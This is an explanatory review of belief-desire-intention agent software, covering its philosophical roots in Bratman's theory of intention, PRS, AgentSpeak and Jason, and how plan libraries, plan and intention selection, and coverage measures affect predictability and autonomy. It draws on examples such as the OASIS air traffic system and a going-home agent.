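# Predictability and Autonomy in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents

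## Belief-desire-intention agents, predictability and autonomy

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps separate records of the current situation (beliefs), its goals (desires) and what it has committed to doing (intentions). It usually acts by matching these records against plans that a human designer wrote in advance. Since the 1980s, programmers have used this approach for systems that must keep working as conditions change, such as air traffic sequencing, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and telephone network management. Because people write the plans beforehand, they can predict much of what the agent will and will not do, but the agent has few options in situations that no plan covers.

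The psychological words are labels for parts of the program. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain that a belief may be a variable, a database entry or a logical expression. But the words come from ordinary talk about people, and they are easiest to understand through an ordinary example. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe someone who sets out to get a book. With a few additions, their example illustrates most of the vocabulary.

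A woman would like to read a certain novel tonight and would also like to go to a concert. These are desires, states of affairs she would like to bring about, and they may conflict. She believes that the bookshop closes at six and that her neighbour owns a copy of the novel. Beliefs may be false, since the neighbour may have given the copy away. When she settles on getting the novel, that desire becomes a goal, a desire she has taken on for pursuit. She knows two recipes for getting a book, buying and borrowing. In a program, such recipes make up the plan library. Each has a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the agent may use the plan. To use the buying plan, for example, she must believe the shop is open. At five o'clock both recipes fit the goal and pass their tests, so both are applicable plans. She chooses to buy the novel. The goal and its chosen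 plan now form an intention, which she is committed to carrying out, although she has yet to decide which street to take or which card to pay with. In a BDI agent, a loop called the interpreter repeatedly updates beliefs, selects plans and executes the next step of an intention.

### Intention as a separate state

Donald Davidson's early theory explains what people do through their beliefs and favourable attitudes, such as desires, without a separate state of intending. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, mentioning the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of such an attitude and a belief.

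The philosopher Michael Bratman argued against views of this kind for much of the 1980s. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that they cannot do both. Bratman (1984) pointed out in *Two Faces of Intention* that it would be irrational to intend both with the same knowledge. People also sometimes choose between two options they find equally attractive, and the choice organises what they do afterwards.

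*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) developed this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. They are commitments that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. An intention controls conduct, whereas even the strongest desire only might. An intention also resists reconsideration and raises problems for further reasoning to solve. In Bratman's example, a person whose strongest desire is to go to Tanner library at noon may still be weighing up a concert, while a person who intends to go has stopped weighing and is looking at the bus schedule.

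Philosophers still dispute whether intentions can be reduced to other mental states. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire suitably combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. On this account, people seldom make plans that conflict with an existing intention because they already believe they will carry the intention out, much as someone who does not expect to be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, instead identify intentions with beliefs produced by practical reasoning. Neither view undermines BDI software. Sinhababu's thesis is about how human minds happen to work, and it explicitly allows that engineers could follow Bratman and build machines whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires.

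Engineers have their own reason for keeping the third record. Rao and Georgeff consider a system that sequences aircraft for landing while the wind shifts. A system following decision theory would choose again after every change, but the wind may well shift again before it finishes calculating. A conventional program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if conditions had changed. To do anything between the two, the system has to store its current choice, which Rao and Georgeff call its intentions. Designers can also inspect this stored choice and attach rules to it, which matters a great deal for predictability.

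### From philosophy to programming languages

Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design on paper, called IRMA, in which an agent's existing plans screen out most new options before it spends time on them. A related system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), was already running by then. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how PRS controlled Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI. PRS had a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of active procedures that served as intentions. The procedures consisted mostly of subgoals rather than fixed sequences of movements, so the robot could set off while later steps were still open. Georgeff and Lansky imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. On its way to fetch a wrench, it notices a malfunction light for one of the station's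 jets, stops to diagnose and correct the fault, and then resumes the errand.

Rao and Georgeff (1991) then developed a logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* that represented possible futures as branching trees and gave intention equal status with belief and desire. An agent's beliefs pick out the worlds it treats as possible, its desires the ones it would like to bring about, and its intentions the ones it has committed to bringing about. In their survey of agent theories, Wooldridge and Jennings contrast this logic with an earlier one by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, which used only beliefs and goals as basic attitudes and defined intention in terms of them.

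Proving theorems in such a logic can take an unbounded amount of time, but an agent at an airport has limited time to act. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper therefore kept the logic for specifying and checking agents, and described a simpler program for running them, based on PRS and its successor dMARS. The program's beliefs are plain facts about the present, and its intentions are stacks of plans from the library. The main application described in the paper, OASIS, assigned one agent to each arriving aircraft and ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. It was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data.

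In 1996, Rao condensed this style of program into AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language. Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini developed Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, and first released it on 6 January 2004, according to Hübner's project news. Dozens of variants exist, but de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan find in *BDI Agent Architectures* that the basic components and the steps of the loop have stayed largely constant.

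The BDI label guarantees less than this continuity might suggest. Pollack made this point in a panel discussion that Georgeff, Pell and colleagues published as *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. A programmer can reject Bratman's claim about commitment and still find it useful to describe a program by its beliefs, desires and intentions, and PRS will run that program. The designer decides how these three affect one another, so knowing that a program is a BDI agent doesn't tell us how firmly it sticks to its plans.

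### Predictability

Predictability is how far a designer or observer can say in advance what the agent will do, or at least what limits its behavior will stay within. It helps to distinguish between bounding the agent's behavior, proving properties of it and anticipating it, because people can succeed at one and fail at another.

Bounding an agent's behaviour means knowing everything it could attempt. A fixed plan library largely achieves this. In Rao and Georgeff's description, the interpreter generates the sequences of actions that it can intend from the library only as it needs them, but the library already determines which sequences are possible. Designers can make the bound tight by limiting the plans they include. An aircraft can reach its assigned landing time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the plans of the OASIS aircraft agents contained only the most fuel-efficient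 trajectories. Designers can therefore tell without running the system that it will not choose a wasteful one. The bound covers only what the agent attempts, because the outcome also depends on conditions such as wind.

A proof establishes that every behaviour inside the bound has some property, for instance that the agent never assigns two aircraft the same landing slot. Knowing all the agent's plans is not enough to establish this, because two harmless plans may do damage when the agent interleaves their steps. Rao and Georgeff hoped for agents that would show "all and only the desired behaviours", provided that the designers know how the environment changes and what behaviour they want. That condition is hard to meet, and a proof about landing slots can be relied on only if its assumptions about aircraft and weather are correct.

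Anticipation is predictability in the everyday sense, the ability to say what the agent will do next. An observer can fail to anticipate an agent even when its designers have bounded and verified all its behaviour. The designers of the space-station robot wrote both the errand and the repair, so breaking off to fix a jet is well within the bound. But an astronaut who is waiting for the wrench and cannot see the malfunction light will guess wrong. To anticipate the robot, the astronaut would need to know its current beliefs and intentions, and its rule for ranking tasks. People can also anticipate someone's next action without knowing the bounds on that person's behaviour. A neighbour may know exactly which train someone will catch tomorrow and have no idea of all the things that person might one day do.

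### Autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent, rather than its designer or a user, settles its goals, means and commitments. In the wrench errand, the astronaut set the goal by asking for the tool. The robot worked out its own route, so it had some autonomy over the means, although it planned with procedures that its designers had supplied. It also had some autonomy over its commitments, because it dropped the errand for a while without asking anyone. Autonomy over commitments involves reconsideration, which is stopping to deliberate again about whether to keep a current intention, and a commitment strategy, which is the rule for when an agent may drop one.

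An agent can have much latitude of one kind and little of another because different parts of the program control each. Its goals come from users or from events the designer made it respond to. Its means depend on its plan library and on whether it can also construct new plans. Its changes of mind depend on its commitment strategy. The sequencing agent in OASIS had considerable freedom over means, since it computed its own landing order and had several methods for doing so. Its designers had fixed its goal, which was to land all aircraft safely and in the best order. They had also fixed its rule for changing its mind. It kept to a schedule until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. An agent with exactly one plan for each goal and broad discretion over which goal to abandon would have nearly the opposite freedoms.

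Gains in autonomy reduce predictability by different amounts. Letting an agent choose among more of its library plans makes its next act harder to anticipate but leaves the bound on its behaviour unchanged, whereas letting it construct new plans changes that bound. An agent that never reconsiders its intentions is easy to anticipate, even when what it is doing no longer makes sense.

### Huber's measure of autonomy

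*Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (Huber, 1999) proposed a way to quantify the autonomy of BDI agents. Huber objected that two existing definitions would count an agent as autonomous even if an outsider dictated everything it pursued. Covrigaru and Lindsay had called an agent autonomous if it had several top-level goals, some of them conditions to maintain over time, and was free to choose between them. Luck and d'Inverno had called it autonomous if it had motivations from which goals could arise. Huber preferred Castelfranchi's idea that autonomy is the separation between outside influences and an agent's goals, and extended it to beliefs, intentions and the plan library.

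The measure counts layers. For an internal structure X, take every path p by which an outside influence can reach X, and count the procedures and intermediate representations, n(p), that lie along it. The autonomy of X is the smallest count:

λ(X) = min n(p), over all paths p from outside to X

At each layer of reasoning, the agent can examine incoming information and reject it. Huber takes the minimum because the easiest way in determines how exposed the structure is. A value of 0 means that outsiders have a direct path into the structure and complete control over it, and infinity means that they cannot affect it. Every value in between is odd because a path consists of k pairs of a procedure and the representation it produces, followed by a final procedure that writes to X, so n(p) = 2k + 1.

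Huber calculated the numbers for JAM, Huber's own BDI system, which descends from PRS. JAM's interpreter normally lists the applicable plans, selects the one with the highest utility and adds it to the intentions. This path has three procedures with two representations between them, for a count of 5. Metalevel plans, which choose among other plans, take a shorter path. So does the Observer, an optional procedure that runs on every cycle and can take in messages and sensor data.

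| Structure | Ordinary route | Metalevel plans | Observer | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan library | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Beliefs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Goals | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A more generous count raises the 3s in the lower rows to 9s, but the result is still 1 because of the Observer. Removing the Observer would raise all three low scores, but a JAM agent usually cannot run for long without it. Huber also grants that the 1 for the plan library is a little misleading. A hostile plan in the library will run only if it fits a goal or belief that comes up, though once it runs, it has complete control of the agent.

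The method's weakness is that it counts layers regardless of what they do. An agent with a camera scores higher for each successive version of an image, from raw picture to sharpened edges to regions, whether or not any stage rejects anything. Huber concedes that adding layers to raise the score eventually becomes "gratuitous". The measure also does not directly address what Huhns and Singh call execution autonomy, the freedom to make decisions while carrying out a plan. The score for intentions reflects how hard it is for an outsider to plant one, not whether the agent may drop one of its own accord. Huber derived all the figures from a formal description of a single architecture, without comparing them with the behaviour of any agent.

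The largest omission in Huber's measure of autonomy is the designer's influence, because Huber treats the files that supply a JAM agent's first beliefs, goals and plans as internal. If an agent gets all its goals and plans from those files and cannot acquire others, its autonomy over goals and plans is infinite by Huber's rule, even though its designer has settled nearly everything it will do. The measure captures resistance to interference while the agent is running. This makes it more relevant to predictability than the name "autonomy" suggests, since a designer's limits on an agent's behaviour hold only as long as nobody else can add to the plan library.

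## How the agent chooses its next action

The plan library limits what a BDI agent can attempt, but the interpreter decides what it does next. Its cycle is short, as de Silva and colleagues present it in their survey. With the selection of plans spelled out, the cycle looks like this:

```
repeat forever
    add new sensor reports, requests and subgoals to the event queue
    update beliefs from the sensor reports
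    take an event e from the queue
    relevant   := library plans whose trigger matches e
    applicable := relevant plans whose context condition holds now
    if applicable is empty
        e fails
    else
        choose one plan p from applicable
        if e is a subgoal, stack p on the intention that posted e
        otherwise start a new intention with p
    choose one intention i
    execute the next step of the top plan in i
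```

An event is anything that may call for a response, such as a sensor report, a user's request or a subgoal from a plan that is already running. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) explains that most implementations treat the arrival of a goal as one more event. Sensor reports go through a belief revision function, which ensures that they do not contradict what the agent already believes, according to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025).

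The interpreter then filters the library twice, first for relevant plans, which suit the event, and then for applicable ones, whose conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs. A plan whose condition contains a variable can pass the second filter several times. For example, a plan for catching a bus may yield a separate candidate for each bus the agent believes is coming. If no plan passes both filters, the event fails, and so does any plan that posted it.

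Finally, the interpreter executes a single step and starts the cycle again. The step may be an action, a change to the agent's beliefs or a new subgoal. Because the cycle updates beliefs before every step, the agent can respond to new information in the middle of a plan.

### Choosing the means late

A subgoal specifies what the agent should achieve but not how. The interpreter looks for a plan only when execution reaches the subgoal, using the agent's beliefs at that moment.

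*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, describes a rover that has to visit two sites, perform an experiment at each and return to base. Its plan for the first site consists of two subgoals, "experiment at site 1" and "return to base". The plan library has three plans for the experiment, one each for a rover at the base, at site 1 and at site 2, and three plans for returning, which also depend on the rover's location. When the rover takes on the task, it commits only to the two subgoals, in that order. It chooses its route home after the experiment, based on where it then believes it is.

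Choosing late lets the agent fit its plans to current circumstances, but it has little foresight. Hierarchical task network planners, which break tasks down with similar recipes, work out a complete sequence before any of it is carried out, so they can discard a bad option after using only computing time. A BDI agent finds out that an option is bad by trying it, and Winikoff and Cranefield stress that it generally cannot backtrack as a planner does, because its actions have already changed the world. Designers can therefore set bounds on the rover's route home in advance, but they cannot predict the route without knowing what the rover will believe when the subgoal comes up.

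### Going home by train, bicycle or bus

Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate plan selection with an agent that has the goal of going home and three plans for it.

| Plan | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is imminent | Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home |
| B | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C | Always true | Walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home |

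Suppose first that the agent believes it is raining and no train is imminent. All three plans are relevant, but only the bus plan is applicable, so the agent walks to the bus stop. The program text and the agent's beliefs together determine this choice.

Now suppose a train is imminent and it is still raining. Plans A and C are both applicable. If the interpreter picks A, the agent walks to the station and checks the train. If the train is late, the check fails, and the interpreter normally tries another applicable plan, which in the rain is to take the bus. The agent learns of the delay only after walking to the station, because the check is the second step of the plan and not part of its context condition.

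On a dry day with a train due soon and a bicycle available, all three plans are applicable. The example depends on three yes-or-no beliefs (train, rain, bicycle), which makes eight combinations. In three of them, the bus is the only option. In the other five, someone who knows the whole program and all the agent's beliefs must also know how the interpreter chooses between plans to predict how the agent will set off for home.

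### Selecting one applicable plan

The formal definitions of BDI languages usually leave open how an agent chooses its next action. Working systems typically fix how the choice is made, as *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) points out. Programmers who customise the choice change the meaning of the language without saying so.

A common fixed rule is to take the first applicable plan in program order. With the plans in the order A, B, C, the agent takes the train if one is imminent, otherwise cycles if it can, and otherwise goes for the bus. Each of the eight combinations now has exactly one result. But if the programmer moves plan C to the top, the agent will always try the bus first, whatever the weather. Program order therefore makes the agent easy to predict but somewhat less modular. Rao and Georgeff praised BDI systems because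 users could add plans without modifying the existing ones. Users can still do this under program order, but a new plan can displace an old one wherever their conditions overlap.

A more flexible rule scores the applicable plans. Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, score them against softgoals, broad aims such as safety or low cost that a plan satisfies to some degree. The designer estimates how well each plan might serve each softgoal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how likely each result is. The agent also has a weight for each softgoal, and the weights add up to 1. The utility of a plan p is

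U(p) = Σ w(g) × E(p, g), summed over all softgoals g

where w(g) is the weight of softgoal g and E(p, g) is the average contribution of p to g, weighted by probability. The agent picks the plan with the highest utility.

Nunes and Luck tested how preferences affect an agent's choice of plan. Their agent can travel to work by bicycle, bus, car or motorcycle, and has preferences about safety, security from robbery, speed, cost and comfort. By their figures, an agent that gives speed a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3 scores the motorcycle at 0.50, the bus and the car at about 0.44 each, and the bicycle at 0.27. If the two weights are swapped and the agent's plans and beliefs stay the same, the bicycle scores highest, at 0.60.

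In 5,000 simulated journeys, each with randomly drawn weights, the utility rule achieved an average satisfaction of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for always driving and 0.60 for choosing at random. The utility rule thus did about 3% better than the crude rule of always driving, under conditions that favoured the utility rule. The agent's estimates were the same probabilities that generated the outcomes, and few designers will know their domain that well. The weights also changed with every journey, which put any rule that ignored them at a disadvantage.

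Choosing plans by score is as deterministic as choosing them by program order, so anyone with the weights and estimates can compute the choice. An observer without them could do no better than guess that this commuter will take the car on every journey, and would be right 58% of the time.

Programmers can also write meta-level rules, which are rules about the agent's own plans and intentions. In the JACK platform, for example, finding more than one applicable plan triggers a special goal, and a meta-level plan handles it by inspecting the candidates and picking one, perhaps by its past success rate. Leask and Logan argue in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that such rules belong in the agent program itself. Several platforms let programmers replace the selection procedure with code in the underlying language, such as Java, but then nobody can tell how the agent program will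 run by reading it alone. A meta-level rule makes the basis of the choice visible, but the choice may still be hard to predict, since a rule that uses success rates can pick different plans as the agent's history grows.

Archibald and colleagues go further and let the agent draw its plan at random, with probabilities proportional to weights that may depend on its beliefs. They worry that an agent always taking its top-ranked plan may get stuck repeating it when a lower-ranked one would have worked better. No one can predict a single draw, but the designer can calculate how likely the agent is to finish its task, which is the more useful prediction for some purposes.

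### Scheduling intentions

An agent with several intentions must also decide which one to advance. This choice can matter more than the choice of plan. Archibald and colleagues compared selection strategies for a robot that wraps two products and moves them to storage before they spoil, and found that plan selection had a limited effect compared with intention selection.

In their work on strategy synthesis, they left every choice open and used model checkers, which explore all the reachable states of a model, to find the best and worst results that any way of choosing could produce. For the rover, the probability of completing both visits ranged from 0 to 1, even though every movement in the model succeeds and each plan is sensible when it runs alone. In the worst case, the rover drives to site 1, switches to its other task before doing the experiment, drives to site 2 and then switches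 back. The language in the study discards plans that have failed, so the rover can eventually run out of ways to move.

The packing robot's probability of success ranged from 0 to 0.6561. The maximum is 0.9⁴ because the robot needs four actions to wrap and move two products, and each action succeeds nine times in ten with the better wrapping. Choosing the cheap wrapping for one product lowers the maximum to 0.3969, and missing the deadlines through poor choices lowers it to 0.

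An agent can schedule its intentions by one of several fixed rules. It can finish one intention before starting another, or work round robin, executing one step of each in turn, as Jason does by default. Agents in the language 3APL execute a step of every intention on each cycle. Leask and Logan find that no rule is clearly best. Finishing one intention at a time minimises interference between intentions and is easy for an observer to follow, but urgent requests have to wait. Round robin treats intentions fairly and lets the agent handle a short, urgent task during a long one, but one intention can undo what another has just set up. Programmers can mark parts of a plan as uninterruptible, although they may overlook some conflicts, and marking too much makes the agent slow to respond.

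The results for the two robots support this. The rover does well if it completes one visit before starting the next. For the packing robot, the best strategy the model checker found switches between tasks. The robot wraps the more urgent product, then wraps the other, and then moves both to storage.

More flexible schedulers check for conflicts before running steps. Leask and Logan wrote one in a few meta-level rules. On each cycle it compares the effects of the next step in every intention, runs the compatible steps and defers the rest, so that an agent does not try to move left for one task and right for another. The programmer must specify the effects of each external action and which effects conflict. The basic version looks only one step ahead, so a household robot can still go to the fridge for one task and then move away for another before it opens the door. Leask and Logan sketch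 an extension that checks all the remaining steps of each plan.

Yao and colleagues, whose work de Silva and colleagues survey, use simulation instead. Their scheduler simulates many pseudorandom ways of interleaving the agent's intentions and advances the intention that does best in the simulations. It can avoid conflicts and detect when a step in one intention would unblock another. However, an observer cannot tell the next step from reading the program and would have to rerun the search to predict it. This approach may work well when people care mainly that every task gets done, but it works poorly when somebody standing next to the robot needs to know which way it will turn.

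Strategy synthesis avoids part of this trade-off. Before the agent runs, the model checker searches for a strategy and produces a list of which choice to make in each state, which the agent then follows as a fixed rule. The quality of the list depends on the objective given to the model checker. The first strategy found for the rover completed both visits but included pointless trips between locations. The model checker produced the obvious route only after Archibald and colleagues added minimising distance to the objective.

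### Sensor reports

Even if the designer fixes both choices, the agent's behaviour still depends on its sensor readings. Rao and Georgeff's formal model separates choice nodes, where the system has options, from chance nodes, where the environment may develop in different ways. Program order and round robin determine what happens at the choice nodes but don't affect the chance nodes. At Sydney airport, the landing system received wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, so it could never observe the whole wind field at once.

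Designers control how a sensor report becomes a belief. The simplest rule records each report as a fact. Observers who can see the sensor readings can then work out the agent's beliefs, but one false reading of "train imminent" is enough to send the agent to the station. Coelho and Nogueira, whose work is also covered in the survey by de Silva and colleagues, put a statistical model between the sensors and the beliefs. The model estimates what is most probably true and passes on only that estimate. This should make the agent less likely to act on a false reading, but observers also have to run the model to work out what the agent currently believes.

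Fixed rules therefore make behaviour predictable only for a given stream of inputs. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues) reports that most methods for verifying BDI agents cover only some of the environments an agent could meet, and so includes sensor information in its checks. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu) proposes monitoring the agent while it runs, because checks made beforehand often give little insight into how it is doing under uncertainty.

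### Goals to do and goals to be

The agent uses its beliefs to choose a plan, but it cannot always tell from them when to stop following the plan. For example, an agent waiting for a bus might get a ride home from a colleague. It would then believe it is at home, but the next step of its plan would still be to catch a bus.

The agent's next action depends on whether its goal is procedural or declarative. A procedural goal is a goal to do something, and the interpreter counts it as achieved when a plan for it has run to the end. The goal is only a name that triggers plans, so the interpreter has no state to compare with the agent's beliefs, and a change in those beliefs will not by itself make the agent drop the goal. An agent with a procedural goal of going home would therefore still try to catch the bus even if it believed it was already home. A declarative goal is a goal to be in some state,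 such as being at home, and the interpreter drops it once the agent's beliefs match that state.

PRS, JACK and Jason use procedural goals, while languages such as GOAL and 2APL use declarative ones. Jason programmers can imitate declarative goals with standard patterns of plans that test for success and failure. The language Can, which Archibald and colleagues used for their robots, has a construct for declarative goals with three parts: a success condition, a program to run and a failure condition. If the program ends or gets stuck before either condition holds, the agent starts it again. The packing robot has a goal of this kind for each product, which succeeds when the product is wrapped and in storage and fails if the product spoils or the robot drops it.

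With a procedural goal, an observer who knows the chosen plan can predict the steps the agent will take if nothing fails, including the useless ones. With a declarative goal, the observer knows the condition under which the agent will stop, but not how many attempts it will make first. The agent's test for that condition is also reliable only if its beliefs are true. For example, a faulty location sensor could cause the agent to believe it was home while it was still at the bus stop.

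An agent can meet its goal and still behave incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every signal at a junction green.

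## Writing the plans in advance

A designer who writes no plan that turns every signal green may still get an all-green junction. Suppose the traffic controller has one plan for north-south traffic and another for east-west traffic. Each plan turns the crossing signals red and then turns its own signals green, so each is safe when it runs alone. But if the controller pursues both plans at once and alternates between their steps, it turns every signal red and then every signal green. Limiting the controller to the four actions in its plan library therefore doesn't prevent a crash.

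### What a plan contains

Besides its trigger and context condition, a plan has a body of actions and subgoals. Georgeff and Ingrand used PRS to handle malfunctions in the space shuttle's thrusters, and they describe one of its plans in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*. A request to open or close a valve triggers the plan. Its context condition looks up the valve's switch and position indicator. When PRS runs the body, it asks an astronaut to set the switch, waits a limited time for the indicator to show the requested position, and reports success or failure.

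The plan has a variable in place of the valve's name, so the designer writes the plan once and the agent fills in the valve. Plans in PRS can also contain branches, loops and calls to themselves. A short library may therefore permit an unlimited number of action sequences, even though anyone reading it can list the kinds of action it contains. Some later languages also let the designer leave the order of some steps open. For example, if a plan has two parallel branches of two steps each, the agent can carry out the four steps in six orders.

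### What the library guarantees

The agent performs an action only if a plan in the library contains it, the plan's trigger has occurred, and the agent believed the plan's context condition when it selected the plan. This holds as long as the interpreter works as specified and nobody adds plans while the agent is running.

This guarantee is most useful for ruling out behaviors. The shuttle system moves a valve by asking an astronaut to set the switch. If reviewers read through the library and find no other plan that moves a valve, they know the system will never move one without a person, whatever its sensors report.

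Which plan runs depends on the agent's beliefs and selection rule, not just on the library. The library also doesn't fix the order in which the agent works through several plans, and that order can matter even when every plan is correct. Georgeff and Ingrand consider a tank with two pressure sensors, one stuck at 170 pounds per square inch and the other correctly showing 245. The stuck sensor sets off an alarm, and one part of the system requests the tank's pressure from another. One plan handles such requests by averaging the two sensors, and another identifies the faulty sensor. If the averaging plan runs first, the system returns 207, which is wrong. If the fault-finding plan runs first, the system ignores the bad sensor and returns 245. To get the right order, Georgeff and Ingrand labelled the fault-finding plan a safety handler and added a metalevel plan that runs safety handlers first.

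The library also doesn't determine what an action does to the world. A valve may jam after the astronaut has set the switch. The designer can write plans that check for this, and the shuttle system has one that warns the crew if the indicator still shows an in-between reading after ten seconds. But such a plan detects only failures that the designer thought of. Even without surprises from outside, a modest library can have far too many possible runs to examine one by one, especially if the agent retries failed goals.

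### Why designers stored plans

The people who built the first BDI systems wanted them to act quickly. As Georgeff and Lansky explained in 1987, planning programs at the time searched through an exponentially growing number of possible action sequences and finished the search before acting, however urgent the situation. These programs also had to settle details too early. On a drive to the airport, for example, the driver learns which lane to take and when to slow down only on the way. A stored procedure made up of subgoals avoids both problems.

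Plans were also written in advance because people often knew the procedure already. Georgeff and Lansky (1986), in *Procedural Knowledge*, observed that much common-sense knowledge takes the form of sequences of actions for reaching particular goals. Rediscovering these by search would be wasteful, and planners of the period could not normally produce the loops and recursion that many of them contain. The shuttle application was an ideal case because NASA had already written malfunction procedures for astronauts and mission controllers, and Georgeff and Ingrand could enter them much as they appeared in the manuals.

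Stored plans were also easier to change. Rao and Georgeff report that when a team working on an air-combat simulation replaced its FORTRAN rules with plans, the time needed to change the simulated pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the team changed its programming language and its whole system at the same time, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement.

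Predictability was not among these reasons. When Georgeff and Lansky listed the features that had contributed most to their robot's success, they named partial planning, quick reactions, procedural knowledge and the ability to reason about its own reasoning. They thought it obviously desirable for such a system to form plans from first principles as well as use its library. The nearest thing to a predictability argument in this early work concerns timing. Georgeff and Ingrand note that PRS notices every new event within a bounded time. If designers can also analyse how long the metalevel plans take, they can prove that the system will deal with each event before a deadline, though this doesn't establish what its response will be.

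The argument that a fixed library makes an agent easier to check came later and does not depend on speed. If planners became fast enough for an airport or a spacecraft, the original case for storing plans would be much weaker, but a designer who wanted to know in advance everything the agent might attempt would still have a reason to keep the library fixed.

### Landing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS, an air traffic system tried out at Sydney airport, shows how much a designer can decide in advance and how much may still be open. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) reports that up to 60 aircraft an hour could land there in good weather, but some combinations of runways allowed only 12. OASIS was built to support the Flow Director, the controller who decided the landing order and asked pilots to change speed, alter their path or circle.

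Each aircraft agent had a library of strategies for meeting its assigned landing time, and the designers restricted what those strategies could propose. Speed changes had to be in steps of 10 knots. Instructions had to stay within the aircraft's performance limits and follow airport rules on noise and curfews. They also had to be practical, so the agent would not normally tell a pilot to slow down after telling them to speed up.

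Within these limits, the agents worked out the details themselves. In Ljungberg and Lucas's example, an aircraft that would otherwise land at 01:02 has a slot at 01:08. Its agent finds that the aircraft could land six minutes later by either slowing from 300 to 230 knots or circling at a holding point until 00:57. It offers both options to the Flow Director, who picks one and can also override the system with different instructions. If the aircraft later drifts off schedule, the agent first tries to adjust the chosen plan. If it can't propose any way to meet the slot, it requests a new one.

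The landing order was much less constrained. Ten aircraft can land in more than 3.6 million orders, so nobody could have written a plan for each. The sequencing agent searched for an order with the least delay or cost, and the system could interrupt the search whenever it needed an answer. The agent then returned the best order it had found and added any remaining aircraft at the end, first come, first served. The order therefore depended partly on how long the agent had been searching. A designer could have listed the kinds of instruction OASIS might suggest to a pilot, but would have had to run the search to know which aircraft would land third.

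OASIS had protections besides its plan library. A separate agent checked that proposed instructions would not bring aircraft too close together, other air traffic controllers remained responsible for keeping them apart, and a person chose between the options. Its trials therefore provide little evidence of how safe a plan library would be without these checks.

### When no plan applies

The aircraft agents in OASIS could ask for a new slot because their designers had foreseen that a slot might become impossible. Without such a response, an agent with no applicable plan fails. Take the agent that can go home by train, bicycle or bus, and suppose its designer had left out the bus plan. On a rainy day with no train imminent, neither remaining plan is applicable, so the goal fails. The agent could still get home by walking to the station and catching a later train. Both actions are in its train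 plan, but it may use that plan only when a train is imminent.

Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues argue in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems* that relying on a plan library compiled in advance curtails an agent's autonomy. The agent can use only the plans its designer provided, so it loses autonomy over means, which limits how well it can cope with situations the designer did not foresee. The designer could try to write a plan for every conceivable situation, but the library would then be very large and lose some of the efficiency that justified having it. They propose letting the agent build plans with a planner while it is running.

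The efficiency argument holds better in some domains than in others. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no belief, so twenty beliefs give more than a million. The designer does not need a separate plan for each, because one plan can serve many situations. In the going-home example, the bus plan alone covers all eight combinations of beliefs. The library becomes unmanageable when many of the situations call for different responses. The argument is also stronger when somebody has already thought the situations through, as NASA had for the shuttle's thrusters, than when no manual exists, as for a robot sent to an unfamiliar building.

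In practice, designers of BDI systems have not usually tried to write a complete plan library. Rao and Georgeff recommend writing plans for the essential situations first and adding more specific ones during debugging. This method always leaves gaps in the library that nobody has found yet.

### Measuring the gaps

In *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection*, Waters, Padgham and Sardina (2014) used a measure of these gaps that Thangarajah and colleagues had proposed. The basic coverage of a plan is the fraction of all possible situations in which its context condition holds. If each belief is equally likely to be true or false, a plan that requires one belief to be true has a basic coverage of 1/2, and a plan that requires two has 1/4.

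Basic coverage does not account for the subgoals that a plan will post later. Extended coverage includes them by using a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into the subgoals and actions it needs. The extended coverage of a plan is its basic coverage multiplied by the coverage of each of its subgoals, because all of them must succeed. The extended coverage of a goal is the sum of its plans' extended coverage, corrected where the plans' conditions overlap.

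Waters and colleagues give an example with five beliefs, A to E. The top goal has two plans. Plan 1 requires A to be true and posts two subgoals, G2 and G3. Plan 2 requires A to be false and posts one subgoal, G4.

| Subgoal | Conditions of its plans | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | B | 1/2 |
| G3 | C or D; D or E | 7/8 |
| G4 | D and E; D but not E; E but not D | 3/4 |

The calculation is then:

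Plan 1: 1/2 × 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/32

Plan 2: 1/2 × 3/4 = 12/32

Top goal: 7/32 + 12/32 = 19/32, or about 0.59

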